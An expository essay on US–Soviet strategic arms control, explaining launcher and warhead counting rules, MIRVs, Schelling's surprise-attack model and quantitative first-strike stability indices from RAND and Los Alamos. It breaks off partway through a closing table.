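# Stability measures in arms control: the START II ban on multiple-warhead land missiles and the question of an AI balance

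## What did US–Soviet treaties count, and what is crisis stability?

In strategic arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union, and after 1991 Russia, have tried to limit by agreement the nuclear weapons that each could land on the other's territory. The first limits date from 1972. For two decades negotiators worked mostly toward equal numbers, and their treaties consist largely of rules for counting. Another way to judge a nuclear balance, also in use during those decades, is by whether the two forces together give either government a reason to fire first. START II, which the American and Russian presidents signed in January 1993, drew considerably on this second approach. It would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. People who now compare rival states' artificial intelligence face a similar choice between measuring who has more and working out who would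 gain by moving early.

### The weapons

Each side could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's territory in three ways. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers, roughly the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union. Most ICBMs stood in silos (hardened underground shafts), and some Soviet ones were later carried on vehicles. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is launched from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber, such as the American B-52 or the Soviet Tupolev-95, carries bombs or cruise missiles. A launcher is the silo, vehicle or tube from which a missile is fired, not the missile itself. A warhead is the nuclear explosive at the missile's tip, inside a reentry vehicle that protects it on the way down.

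From about 1970 one missile could carry several warheads, which the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* calls multiple independently targeted reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. After the booster drops away, a dispenser called the bus maneuvers and releases the warheads one after another, each on a course to its own target. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried up to ten. A single MIRVed missile can therefore threaten several enemy missiles.

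### From launchers to warheads

The first agreement, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972 as part of SALT I, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, was a freeze meant to last five years while their diplomats negotiated a better agreement. The United States then had 1,054 ICBM launchers, according to the official narrative in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including some still under construction. Neither country could start building more fixed ICBM launchers. The United States could have up to 710 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each new one above a base level of 656 and 740 respectively had to replace an older launcher. In total, the Soviet Union kept 2,358 missile launchers and the United States 1,710.

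The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* explains that Washington could accept these unequal numbers because the agreement left out bombers and the American aircraft based within reach of Soviet territory. It also left out warheads, and although the United States had added no missiles since 1967, it was fitting MIRVs to the ones it had.

The treaties counted launchers largely because satellites could see them. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* translates as reconnaissance satellites. A silo takes months to dig and cannot move. Satellites could also see it being destroyed, which meant cutting the power and cables, blowing up the shaft and filling it with dirt. But they cannot show whether a missile in its silo carries one warhead or ten, and a spare missile in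 a shed is just as hard to find. In *The START Proposal*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Lowenthal (1982) writes that the SALT I launcher limits partly reflected what monitoring could and could not do. On-site inspectors could have checked both warheads and spare missiles, but Lowenthal doubted that Moscow, or perhaps even Washington, would accept them.

In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on equal ceilings for both sides. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives these as 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be MIRVed systems. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the full treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. Its text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, lowers the overall ceiling to 2,250 and sets smaller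 limits within it: 1,320 for MIRVed missiles together with bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles, 1,200 for MIRVed missiles alone, and 820 for MIRVed ICBMs. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both kept to it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

SALT II also limited the number of warheads on each type of missile. Each side could watch the other's test missiles release their warheads, so the negotiators presumed that every missile of a given type carried the most that its type had ever released, and they banned any increase. The agreed figures were ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19, four for the SS-17 and seven for the American Minuteman III, which in fact carried three. Each side could introduce one new type of ICBM, with no more than ten warheads. The ceilings still applied to launchers, so an SS-18 and a Minuteman III each counted as one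 toward the limit of 820, a flaw that critics attacked in the early 1980s.

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, was the first US–Soviet treaty to limit warheads separately. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* required each side to reduce its forces within seven years to at most 1,600 delivery vehicles (missiles with their launchers, and bombers) and 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. These limits applied to *attributed* warheads, the number the treaty assigns to a missile or bomber regardless of how many it actually carries. For missile types already in service, that number came from an agreed database. For new types, it was normally the most warheads the type had released in a test.

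START I counted fewer warheads on bombers than they could carry. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, for the first 150 and 180 aircraft respectively, although the SALT II negotiators had allowed for as many as twenty such missiles on a single plane. A bomber with only gravity bombs or shorter-range missiles counted as one. A force with 6,000 attributed warheads could therefore hold many more real ones. This undercounting makes more sense as a way to steer both sides toward weapons that take hours to arrive and are poor tools for a surprise attack than as an attempt at an accurate count. Within its overall limits, START I also capped heavy ICBMs, in practice the SS-18, at 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads.

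### What equal numbers were for

Numerical parity is equality in whatever the two sides have agreed to count. Its military use was to stop either side from outbuilding the other. During the SALT I negotiations, the Soviet ICBM force grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500, at about 200 missiles a year, and a planner in 1971 could not know where the growth would stop. A common ceiling limited it and removed each side's excuse for building more to counter the other's projected lead.

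Politically, parity let each government show allies and domestic critics that it had not accepted second place. SALT II's preamble refers to "equality and equal security". Caring about appearances made some sense, since nobody could say how many extra weapons would give a real advantage; Lowenthal thought the question might always remain partly one of perception. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the search for stability cannot by itself explain the negotiations, because the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to a world that the two of them dominated. If that is right, it would be unfair to judge SALT only as a failed attempt to remove the incentive to strike first.

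They knew about the incentive. On May 9, 1972, before the signing, the American delegation stated that later talks should "constrain and reduce on a long-term basis threats to the survivability" of both sides' retaliatory forces. By that month, according to the Pentagon's historians at the OSD Historical Office, the Soviet build-up had turned American superiority into parity. The Soviets were also developing accurate, MIRVed missiles that were emerging as a threat to the Minuteman force in its silos.

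### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In 1958, before any of these treaties, the American economist Thomas Schelling argued against judging a balance by its totals in his paper "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack". Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, recounts that by October 1957 the US Air Force was putting up to a third of its nuclear bombers on fifteen-minute alert, so that an attack could not catch them on the ground. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how that might go wrong. American and Soviet bombers could take off on separate false alarms and sight each other over the Arctic, where each side would conclude that the other had started a war.

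Schelling (1960) begins the chapter version of the paper, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would be glad to leave, and the householder would be glad to see him go. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks *he* is about to shoot, and so on, until somebody fires in self-defense. A fight can break out this way even if neither man is stronger than the other.

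Schelling then tried to find out whether this spiral could catch two people who reason correctly. Say that peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h*, some fraction of 1, and being the victim of one costs *h*. Say also that there is a probability *P* that the other side will attack for no good reason, through madness or accident or because its leaders want war more than anyone realizes. Then

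- holding fire is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*,
- attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*,

and holding fire is the better choice as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*. With *h* at one half, each side waits unless it puts the chance of an unprovoked attack above 50 percent.

This is less alarming than the burglar example, because below the threshold the two sides' fears do not feed on each other. Each side can see that the other lacks sufficient cause to strike, so both wait. If either side's *P* exceeds the threshold, both attack. Much then depends on *h*, how much a successful first strike would gain. Schelling adds in a footnote that if surprise works only with probability *Q*, the threshold becomes 1 − *Qh*. In the example, reducing the chance of success from certainty to a half raises the threshold from 50 to 75 percent. A government can therefore be safer if its enemy can see that it is unable to launch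 a surprise attack, and it might even benefit from paying to improve the enemy's warning system.

The spiral returns once warning systems can err. Suppose nobody decides to attack, and each side chooses only how readily to treat a doubtful radar blip as real. A side that grows more afraid will usually choose to be readier, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm and gives the other side reason to become readier too. These adjustments die away if both sides react mildly, but escalate toward war if both react strongly. Wilson traces this part of the paper to Schelling's early training in models of the national economy, where one person's spending is another's income and a shock either fades or grows. Wilson also argues that other strategists adopted the word "stability" to justify basing plans they had already settled on. That doesn't change the threshold between fading and escalation,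 but it is a good reason to ask what anyone who calls a weapon "stabilizing" has actually worked out.

### Size, survival and two kinds of stability

A companion chapter, "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", replaces the algebra with an example of two gunfighters in a Western. They are perfectly matched, since either can kill the other, but this doesn't make them safe, because whoever draws first lives. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would have a reason to draw first.

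Schelling concluded that counting bombers and missiles is the wrong way to assess a force whose job is to deter. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving. Deterrence depends on the second-strike force, the weapons that would be left after an enemy attack. Schelling sorted weapons by the same standard. At one end is the missile that is well hidden but too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, so its owner can wait without losing it and gains nothing by firing first. At the other is the weapon that must be fired early, either because it would not survive an attack or because it is only good for a counterforce attack, which targets the other side's weapons before they are launched. Most weapons fall somewhere between. Schelling put the missile submarine near the safe end and thought Americans should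 be content for the Soviets to have it too. He recognized that this reasoning is grim, because it protects the weapons and leaves the cities as hostages.

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side has, or thinks the other has, a reason to strike first in a crisis. The definition includes what each side thinks because, as in the example of the burglar, a side may strike first if it fears the other is about to. Officials commonly used the phrase by the 1980s. Hermann reports in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* that when former defense secretary Robert McNamara was asked in 1987 what advice he would give the next president, he said the president should seek agreements that would increase crisis stability.

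Arms-race stability is a different property and belongs to peacetime. A balance has it when neither side could get a decisive advantage by building more, so that neither feels much pressure to try. Schelling did not use the term, but he gave a neat illustration. Suppose that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200. If it starts with 400 the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. The required superiority climbs from one-to-one to three-to-one, and cheating or racing becomes steadily less rewarding as the equal totals *rise*. (The sum assumes one warhead per missile. MIRVs spoil it.)

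Careless deep cuts can therefore do harm, and Lowenthal saw an example in 1982. Ronald Reagan had proposed equal limits of 5,000 warheads on 850 missiles. If negotiators counted each missile as carrying the most warheads it had ever released in a test, both sides would have had to scrap so many launchers that a first strike might start to look feasible, because there would be fewer targets.

The two kinds of stability can also come apart. Two countries that have stopped building, and keep all their missiles in vulnerable silos, have no arms race and a very dangerous crisis ahead of them. Two countries that add submarines every year may be wasting a great deal of money in considerable safety. Equality of numbers guarantees neither kind, and for crisis stability the point fits in two lines:

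Give each side 1,000 missiles that the other can destroy by firing first, and the forces are equal and unstable.

Give one side 1,000 missiles and the other 300, all on submarines that nobody can find, and the forces are unequal and stable.

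## Why does a missile with many warheads reward firing first?

Whether an attacker gains by striking missile silos first depends mostly on how many warheads each silo holds. If a silo holds ten, the attacker can destroy all ten with one or two of its own. Against silos that hold only one each, the attacker on average uses more warheads than it destroys.

### The exchange ratio

Suppose that every missile under attack carries *m* warheads, and that each attacking warhead has a probability *p* of destroying the silo at which it lands. An attacker who sends one warhead to each silo destroys, on average,

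*m* × *p*

warheads for each one spent. This is the exchange ratio. Above 1, the attacker gains on the victim. Sending a second warhead helps only where the first has failed. Both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², so the ratio for two warheads per silo is

*m* × [1 − (1 − *p*)²] / 2.

If *p* is 0.8, the first warhead fired at a ten-warhead missile destroys eight warheads on average. The second adds 1.6, and a third would add only 0.32, less than the one warhead it uses. An attacker who cares only about the warhead count therefore stops at two. Against a single-warhead missile, even the first shot is a loss, since it uses one warhead to destroy an average of 0.8. Better weapons cannot turn this into a gain, because *p* never exceeds 1. If the missile carries two warheads, however, the first shot destroys an average of 1.6 and the attacker gains.

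Now give each side 1,000 warheads and let one of them fire first:

| How each side carries its 1,000 warheads | Attacker spends | Attacker destroys | Attacker has left | Victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with ten warheads each | 200 | about 960 | 800 | about 40 |
| 1,000 missiles with one warhead each | 1,000 | about 800 | 0 | about 200 |

When two equal forces have ten-warhead missiles, a first strike leaves the attacker with 800 warheads and the victim with 40 within half an hour. Both governments know that whichever fires first gains this advantage. In Schelling's terms, *h*, the gain from a successful surprise attack, is large for each of them. With single-warhead missiles, a full attack uses all the attacker's warheads and leaves the victim with 200. A smaller attack also leaves the attacker behind, because 500 warheads would destroy only about 400, leaving the attacker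 with 500 and the victim with about 600.

The ratio depends on how many warheads the *target* carries. The attacker's own MIRVs only reduce the number of missiles it must fire. The 200 warheads in the first row, for example, fit on 20 missiles. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, call the combination of these effects a double advantage.

The example generously assumes that the attacking missiles are reliable, or at least that the 0.8 figure already accounts for all breakdowns. It also assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, and that the victim's missiles stay in their silos until the attack arrives.

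### What sets the kill probability

The standard formula for *p* needs only two distances. The lethal radius, *LR*, is how close a warhead must explode to destroy the silo. The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads fall. In *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), a memoir for RAND, Glenn Kent, a general who ran the US Air Force's studies office, gives the silo's chance of surviving one shot as 0.5 raised to the power *LR*²/CEP². So

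*p* = 1 − 0.5^(*LR*²/CEP²).

If the two distances are equal, *p* is one half. The lethal radius grows with the cube root of the explosive yield and shrinks as the silo gets harder. If a one-megaton warhead can destroy a given silo from 1,000 feet, it would take an eight-megaton warhead to destroy it from 2,000 feet.

Bunn and Tsipis estimated that a half-megaton Soviet warhead would destroy an American Minuteman silo if it landed within roughly 300 meters. They assumed that half the warheads from the best Soviet missiles would land within 250 meters of their target (the circular error probable, or CEP). At that accuracy, one warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying the silo, and two have an 86 percent chance.

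Accuracy matters much more than yield. Halving the CEP multiplies the exponent by four, which would otherwise take eight times the yield. In the Minuteman example, a CEP of 125 meters would raise the single-shot kill probability from 63 to 98 percent. Kent applied this relationship to a proposal to improve Minuteman's own ability to destroy silos. Raising the yield from 250 to 400 kilotons would have multiplied the exponent by 1.37, and reducing the CEP by a factor of 1.2 would have multiplied it by 1.44. The new warhead would have cost about six times as much as the new guidance system, and the Air Force initially approved only the guidance.

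Estimates of an enemy's *p* are therefore very sensitive to errors about the enemy's accuracy, and the United States made a large one. American intelligence credited the improved SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles of the late 1970s with a CEP of 220 to 280 meters. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) found from Soviet archives that Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400 meters. With a lethal radius of 300 meters, that difference lowers *p* from 55–72 percent to 32–40 percent. Podvig estimates that in 1991 the Soviet force could barely match the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had reported ten years earlier.

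How much this error matters again depends on *m*. When *p* is 0.35, a warhead fired at a three-warhead Minuteman III destroys about one warhead on average. A warhead fired at an MX, the American missile that carried ten, still destroys an average of 3.5.

### An attack on a thousand silos

The two-shot figure is much less certain to hold across a whole missile force. Bunn and Tsipis started from the result that alarmed Washington, in which 2,000 Soviet warheads destroy nearly 90 percent of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. If only three quarters of the attacking missiles work, the figure falls to 72 percent. A 10 percent error in the estimated CEP would lower it to 66 percent, and silos 20 percent harder than expected would lower it to 68 percent. Both errors are plausible, because the Soviets fired most of their test missiles over 6,500 kilometers, not the nearly 10,000 of many wartime paths,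 and nobody has ever tested a silo against a nuclear explosion.

Mistakes that affect many missiles at once are worse for a planner than independent ones, which average out over two thousand misses. A wrong assumption about the wind or the gravity field over one missile base could make many missiles miss together.

The attacking warheads would also interfere with each other, which specialists call fratricide. The first explosion over a silo can destroy a second warhead arriving at the same time, and for minutes afterward the rising cloud holds particles that would wreck a warhead flying into it at six kilometers a second. The attacker can wait for the larger debris to fall, but the surviving missiles may be launched in the meantime, because a missile climbs slowly enough to pass through the cloud with little harm. Fratricide and these escapes reduce the 72 percent to 56 percent. The attacker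 could try to keep the missiles in their silos by exploding additional warheads overhead. If accuracy, reliability, yield and hardness all turn out unfavorable to the attacker, and fratricide occurs too, the attack destroys only 45 percent of the silos even if no missile escapes between the waves.

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), chaired by Brent Scowcroft, was more pessimistic and judged that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American ICBM silos with only part of their ICBM force. Podvig's figures make the lower estimates look closer to the truth for that date.

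Even so, the uncertainties protect some missiles much better than others. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that a third wave against Minuteman would use 1,000 Soviet warheads to destroy about 250 American ones. They also examined a Reagan administration proposal to put 100 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, in Minuteman silos. Two hundred Soviet warheads, half of them very large, would destroy 770 MX warheads even with fratricide and bad luck. Uncertainty about reliability and accuracy can undermine an attack on a dispersed force, but when each silo holds ten warheads, an attack can fall well short of expectations and still destroy more warheads than it uses.

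### Warheads per aimpoint

A side with warheads to spare may be able to accept a poor exchange ratio and still attack. In 1983 the Soviet ICBM force had more than 5,000 warheads, and the American one about 2,150. Aiming two Soviet warheads at every American silo would have used about 2,100 and left about 3,000. A second measure, warheads per aimpoint, accounts for this surplus by dividing the attacker's usable warheads by the number of separate targets, or aimpoints, he must destroy.

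Kent had a version of this argument in the early 1960s, before MIRVs, when he attended an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT. In his example, a treaty would allow each side 800 units of destructive power, which it could put on 100 large missiles or 800 small ones. Its enemy, also with 800 units, could aim eight at each large missile but only one at each small missile. Kent expected both sides to choose small missiles under such a ceiling. The treaties of the 1970s limited launchers instead, which encouraged each side to put as much destructive power as possible on each missile.

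With MIRVs, cutting launchers may not improve the ratio of attacking warheads to aimpoints. If each side has *N* silos and each missile carries *m* warheads, the attacker has *mN* warheads for *N* aimpoints, or *m* per aimpoint. This ratio changes only if *m* is reduced, so halving both forces leaves it the same.

START I halved the number of SS-18s but left the incentive to attack American silos much as it was. The treaty cut the missiles from 308 to 154 and their warheads from 3,080 to 1,540, but the United States planned to reduce its own silo-based missiles from 1,000 to 550 at the same time. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *START II Treaty* (1995) points out that the number of SS-18 warheads per American silo therefore fell only from 3.08 to 2.80. The remaining SS-18s could still have delivered two warheads to every silo, with 440 left over. Each silo would also have remained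 at least as attractive a target. By the force estimates that the committee printed, American ICBMs carried an average of 2.5 warheads at the end of 1994 and would have carried 2.6 under START I. The remaining incentive to attack silos was part of the case for START II, which would have abolished the SS-18.

### The pressure to launch on warning

A government that fears losing its silos can launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead arrives. Some commanders reserved the term "launch under attack" for a launch that waits for further confirmation, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, according to the National Security Archive (2019). If launch on warning works, the attack hits empty silos and the exchange ratio drops to zero.

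Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary, argued in 1970 that this prospect would make a strike on the Minuteman fields "relatively risky and unattractive". As Carter's defense secretary, he later supported adding a launch-under-attack option to the American nuclear war plan. The Congressional Research Service (1981) listed launching on warning among nine ways to deal with the vulnerability of ICBMs. That option required the least new construction. The others included hiding the MX among many shelters, defending it with antimissile weapons, and relying on bombers and submarines alone.

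It also left very little time. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries. Radars in the early 1960s gave around fifteen minutes' warning, and satellites in the early 1970s gave more. Analysts estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That left some twenty minutes at best to detect the attack, confirm it was real, reach the president and decide whether to launch missiles that nobody could recall.

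William Odom, an officer on Carter's national security staff, wrote in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for launching on warning, and that the American missiles would in any case be striking empty Soviet silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, thought launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. On November 9, 1979, the North American air defense command received a false warning of a Soviet attack. Much earlier, according to a witness, Robert McNamara had told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary, even if the alternative required 10,000 Minuteman missiles, which would have given an attacker more targets to hit.

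Under Ronald Reagan's directive, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but it would leave Soviet planners uncertain about what it might do. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, has argued that launch on warning became central to the Soviet posture, and later the Russian one, as Moscow's warning systems improved. According to the National Security Archive, Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia still has such a posture.

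MIRVs make waiting riskier. A president who doubts a warning and holds fire risks losing one warhead per silo if each missile carries one, and ten per silo if the missiles are MXs. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in 1995 that the danger of losing so many warheads at once "argued for launching these weapons before they could be disabled". Launching on warning reduces what an enemy can gain from a deliberate attack, but it increases the risk of war by mistake. It therefore also increases the risk of the spiral that Schelling feared between two sides whose warning systems can err.

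### Submarines and mobile missiles

The exchange ratio applies only if the attacker knows where to aim. A submarine on patrol may carry far more warheads than any silo, but the attacker does not know where it is. In port, an American Trident submarine with 24 missiles of eight warheads each puts 192 warheads at one known pier, without a silo's protection. Kent ranks submarines in port as an attacker's most lucrative targets, ahead of bombers on the ground and missiles in silos, and ranks the ocean patrol areas among the least lucrative. The Senate committee's rule of thumb was that 65 percent of Trident warheads would survive a first strike, close to the share of the submarines at sea, compared with 10 percent for missiles in silos.

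In 1983, at least, submarines were also poor weapons for a first strike against silos, partly because a crew could not determine the submarine's position and speed precisely enough to aim accurately. But *ICBM vulnerability*, a review in the *American Journal of Physics*, predicted that by the mid-1990s American silos would be vulnerable to Soviet ICBMs, and perhaps to submarine missiles as well.

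Putting missiles on trucks or trains reduces the reward for firing first only when they are moving about. The committee put their survival rate at 10 percent in their garrisons, the same as for silos, and at 80 to 100 percent once they had scattered. An attacker who cannot find the scattered missiles has to blanket the whole area with explosions. Kent worked through a case in which one warhead destroys everything within an area of 3.5 square kilometers and all the missiles must stay in a zone of 2,500 square kilometers. Two hundred attacking warheads then destroy about a quarter of the missiles, whether the zone holds 50 or 500.

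The size of the zone is critical. Suppose both sides have equal numbers of single-warhead missiles and each wants 300 to survive an all-out attack. In a zone of 2,500 square kilometers, no more than about 263 can survive, because adding missiles to both sides also enlarges the attack each faces. In 3,000 square kilometers the maximum is about 315, so both sides can reach 300. Negotiators had reason to prefer a small zone, because it makes the missiles easier to count, but a zone that is too small takes away the safety that mobility was supposed to provide.

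Mobile missiles must also leave their garrisons before an attack arrives, which in practice means during a crisis, and the other side may see them leave. American planners who wanted the option of a preemptive strike listed the dispersal of Soviet nuclear forces as one sign of a coming attack, so a government moving its missiles to safety could look like it was preparing to fire them.

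## How can the incentive to strike first be put into a number?

The exchange ratio counts warheads, but a government deciding whether to fire would care more about what the enemy's surviving warheads could do to its country. The ratio also covers only one kind of missile at a time, but real forces mixed silos, submarines and bombers. In the 1980s a small team at RAND instead compared estimates of how much a country would suffer if it struck first and how much it would suffer if it waited and the enemy struck first.

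### The RAND index

Glenn Kent, who led the team, recalls in a RAND memoir doubting the usual test of deterrence, which asked whether the Soviet Union would lose more by attacking than by leaving things as they were. The answer was always yes, because a fairly modest number of surviving American weapons could do enormous damage. But in a crisis, Soviet leaders might not believe that they could leave things as they were. They would compare the loss from striking first with the loss from waiting, which Kent defined as the loss from going second multiplied by the probability that the other side would attack. American leaders would make the same comparison.

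*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as a balance in which neither superpower believes a crisis would give the other a motive to attack. Kent treated this as one part of crisis stability, which also depends on stress, bad information and misread intentions. He didn't think anyone could quantify those factors, so the team analyzed only the two sides' forces.

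The calculation begins with the attacker, who works down Kent's ranking of targets, starting with submarines in port, and stops when another shot would do little more to limit the retaliation. Each side can then use its remaining weapons against what Kent called the other's "value", meaning its population, war industry, national leadership and forces for regional wars. A curve converts the number of weapons into the percentage of value damaged. The curve flattens as it rises because the most valuable targets are hit first. American value was more concentrated, so 2,000 weapons would damage 80 percent of it but only about 55 percent of Soviet value.

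Each side's cost is the damage it suffers, plus a smaller charge for the damage it fails to inflict:

*C* = *D*(self) + λ × [1 − *D*(enemy)].

Kent set the weight λ at 0.3 because he thought each government would care more about protecting its own country than about harming the other. If 2,000 weapons landed on each country, the cost would be 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.94, for the United States and 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.61, for the Soviet Union.

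The team calculated this cost four times, once for each side going first (*C*₁) and once for each going second (*C*₂). The first-strike stability index is the product of two ratios:

Index = (*C*₁/*C*₂ for the United States) × (*C*₁/*C*₂ for the Soviet Union).

If striking first doesn't lower either side's cost of war, both ratios are 1 and so is the index. If striking first would lower either side's cost to zero, the index is 0.

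Under Kent's definition of the cost of waiting, if peace costs nothing, striking first has the lower expected cost only when *C*₁ is less than *C*₂ times the probability of an enemy attack. The ratio *C*₁/*C*₂ is therefore the probability of attack above which a leader does better to strike first. At a ratio of 0.6, a leader who puts that probability at 50 percent should wait, and one who puts it at 70 percent should strike first. The ratio serves the same purpose as the threshold 1 − *h* in Schelling's model, but with *h* replaced by an estimate of what the weapons would do. Kent, however, normally used the index only to rank one pair of forces against another, and did not trust its absolute level.

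### What the index showed about cuts

Kent and colleagues worked through hundreds of cases on handheld calculators. They found that the forces of the late 1980s were fairly stable, even though many silos were vulnerable, because each side would keep enough other weapons to do severe damage in return. They also found that arms reductions alone did little to improve the index and could lower it. They concluded that the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than the totals.

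Arms cuts can reduce first-strike stability if they remove weapons that an attacker cannot find. If a treaty halves the number of missile submarines and the navy keeps the same share of them at sea, it also halves the number of these hidden weapons. A ban on mobile land missiles would have a similar effect. Conversely, both sides could add weapons without harming first-strike stability, as long as each kept a large force that the other could not target. The team also found that some cheating would help, though they decided not to emphasize this. If each side knew that the other had hidden extra missiles, but not where, those missiles would be safe from attack and would discourage a first strike.

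Contrary to common opinion, sending submarines to sea, moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons and putting bombers on runway alert also raised the index, because these steps left fewer weapons exposed. In his RAND memoir, Kent recommends that leaders regard such steps early in a crisis as stabilizing. The calculation leaves out the danger that the other side would take these steps for preparations to attack. Kent did prefer weapons that were safe from attack every day, so that no leader had to decide to protect them in a crisis.

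Stability in this sense conflicts with other aims. A government that wants to limit the damage from a nuclear war must be able to destroy the enemy's weapons, and that ability lowers the index. The United States also relied on the danger of uncontrolled escalation to protect its allies in Europe, and a very stable balance reduces that danger. Around 1985, an American interagency group objected to one of Kent's arms control proposals because it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviets to make their forces less vulnerable. By Kent's reasoning, less vulnerable Soviet forces were a benefit. The group removed the sentence after he protested.

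### A model small enough to work by hand

The RAND calculation requires a full list of both sides' forces. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, reduces the same idea to a few equations for two identical forces made up entirely of vulnerable missiles. Each side has *M* missiles with *m* warheads each. The attacker fires a fraction *f* of its warheads at the enemy's missiles and the rest at value targets, so the first strike on value is

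*F* = (1 − *f*)*mM*.

Each enemy missile receives *fm* warheads on average. If each warhead destroys its target with probability *p*, a missile survives with probability (1 − *p*)^(*fm*), and the retaliation is

*S* = *mM*(1 − *p*)^(*fm*).

All the surviving warheads land on the attacker's value targets. There are 1/*k* such targets on each side, and a strike of *F* warheads destroys a fraction 1 − e^(−*kF*) of them, which flattens out in the same way as RAND's curve. The costs of going first and second are then

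*C*₁ = [1 − e^(−*kS*) + *L*e^(−*kF*)] / (1 + *L*),

*C*₂ = [1 − e^(−*kF*) + *L*e^(−*kS*)] / (1 + *L*).

*L* plays the same role as Kent's λ. The side that strikes first suffers *S* and inflicts *F*, and the reverse is true for the other side. The index is *I* = *C*₁/*C*₂. Because the two sides are identical, Kent's product would be *I*², so a Los Alamos index of 0.6 corresponds to 0.36 on the RAND scale.

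In one example, each side has 1,000 missiles with three warheads each and 1,000 value targets, and each warhead has a kill probability of 0.6. Canavan finds that the attacker does best by firing about 70 percent of its 3,000 warheads at missiles, which leaves *F* = 900 for value targets. Each enemy missile receives 2.1 warheads on average and survives with probability 0.4^2.1, or 0.146, so the enemy has about *S* = 438 warheads left to strike back. The retaliation is about half as large as the attacker's strike on value targets, and *I* is about 0.6.

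With one warhead per missile, the best fraction drops to about a quarter. *F* is then 750 and *S* is about 795, so the retaliation is slightly larger than the first strike and *I* is about 1. The survival formula is only approximate here, because it assigns a quarter of a warhead to each silo. An attacker would actually send 250 warheads to 250 silos and destroy 150 of them, leaving 850 missiles. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, uses this simpler rule whenever there is less than one attacking warhead per missile. Using it raises *I* slightly, to about 1.09 if *L* is 0.5.

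The result depends on whether the attacker can choose *f*. When Canavan held the allocation fixed and varied the number of warheads, the index reached 1 at about two warheads per missile, which would make two-warhead missiles look safe. It reached 1 only for single-warhead missiles when the attacker could choose the best allocation for each case.

The kill probability, *p*, matters at least as much. With three warheads per missile, Canavan found that the index rises to 1 if *p* falls to 0.4. If the attacker still fires 70 percent of its warheads at missiles and *L* is 0.5, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.8 in the equations cuts the retaliation from 438 warheads to 102 and the index from 0.61 to 0.29. This contradicts Canavan's statement that the results do not depend strongly on *p* in that range. In this model, the American overestimate of Soviet accuracy in the late 1970s would lower the index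 from 1 or more to between about 0.4 and 0.7.

### One hundred missiles a side

Canavan then reduced the forces from 900 missiles a side to 100. The index for single-warhead missiles stayed near 1 throughout. The index for three-warhead missiles rose as the force shrank, and at 100 missiles it was within about 10 percent of the single-warhead index. De-MIRVing, which has a large advantage at 1,000 missiles, had nearly none at 100.

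The table works out four cases from the equations, using Canavan's allocations and setting *L* at 0.5.

| Force on each side | *f* | *F* | *S* | *C*₁ | *C*₂ | Ratio *C*₁/*C*₂ | Difference *C*₂ − *C*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 missiles, three warheads | 0.70 | 900 | 438 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 missiles, one warhead | 0.25 | 750 | 795 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| 100 missiles, three warheads | 0.55 | 135 | 66 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
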